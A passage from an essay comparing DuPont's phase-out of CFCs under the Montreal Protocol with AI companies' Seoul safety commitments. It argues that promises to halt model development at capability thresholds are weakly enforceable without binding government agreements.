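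That was an early if-then commitment, and DuPont itself decided when the evidence was good enough. The company looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but scaled back the work around 1980, when new regulation seemed less likely. An industry group it belonged to lobbied against further controls. Scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1986, when governments were already negotiating, DuPont announced its support for international limits. American producers had reason to fear that Congress would otherwise restrict them but not their European competitors.

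Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three American senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over much of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

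DuPont supported a treaty before there was one, but promised to stop making CFCs only afterwards. The immediate cause of the promise was the new scientific report, and DuPont might have acted on it even without the treaty. But the treaty had already guaranteed that the market for CFCs would shrink and the market for substitutes would grow. In 1990 governments tightened the limits to a complete phase-out, which would have been much harder if producers had not said that substitutes were coming.

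The treaty's members also agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later to stop selling CFCs to them. Rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch to alternatives. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined. The world has phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls, and a UN-backed scientific panel expects the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

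Outsiders could check some of this themselves because they needed no permission to sample the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Air samples would not reveal a secret AI training run, though its data centre would be hard to hide.

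Like the CFC industry, the AI industry has few leading producers, some of whom now ask for international limits. As with DuPont in 1986, their support is useful to governments even if it is partly self-interested. But the danger from CFCs was easier to establish. Scientists had measured the damage by 1988, whereas AI companies still disagree about how to tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

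### What the companies were giving up

CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could expect to earn more from the substitutes. A company that sells synthetic DNA loses one order when it turns away a suspicious customer. Clothing brands compete on price and fashion rather than on fire safety in factories. Chemical companies can cut their emissions without selling fewer chemicals.

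The strongest Seoul promise would limit the core business of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is building more capable models. If chemical companies didn't reliably keep a much less demanding promise when there were no penalties for breaking it, there is little reason to expect AI companies to keep this one when doing so would hurt them.

Most of what the companies promised in Seoul, such as testing models, securing their weights and publishing frameworks, takes money and staff but doesn't require a company to stop competing. These commitments are similar to requirements to install fire doors, and a contract with inspectors and arbitration might well be enough to enforce them. The Montreal Protocol is the closest precedent for holding back a model. In that case, governments bound all the producers, and chemists supplied an alternative product. An AI company that stopped at a threshold could keep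 selling its existing models, but it would have no substitute for the one it gave up.
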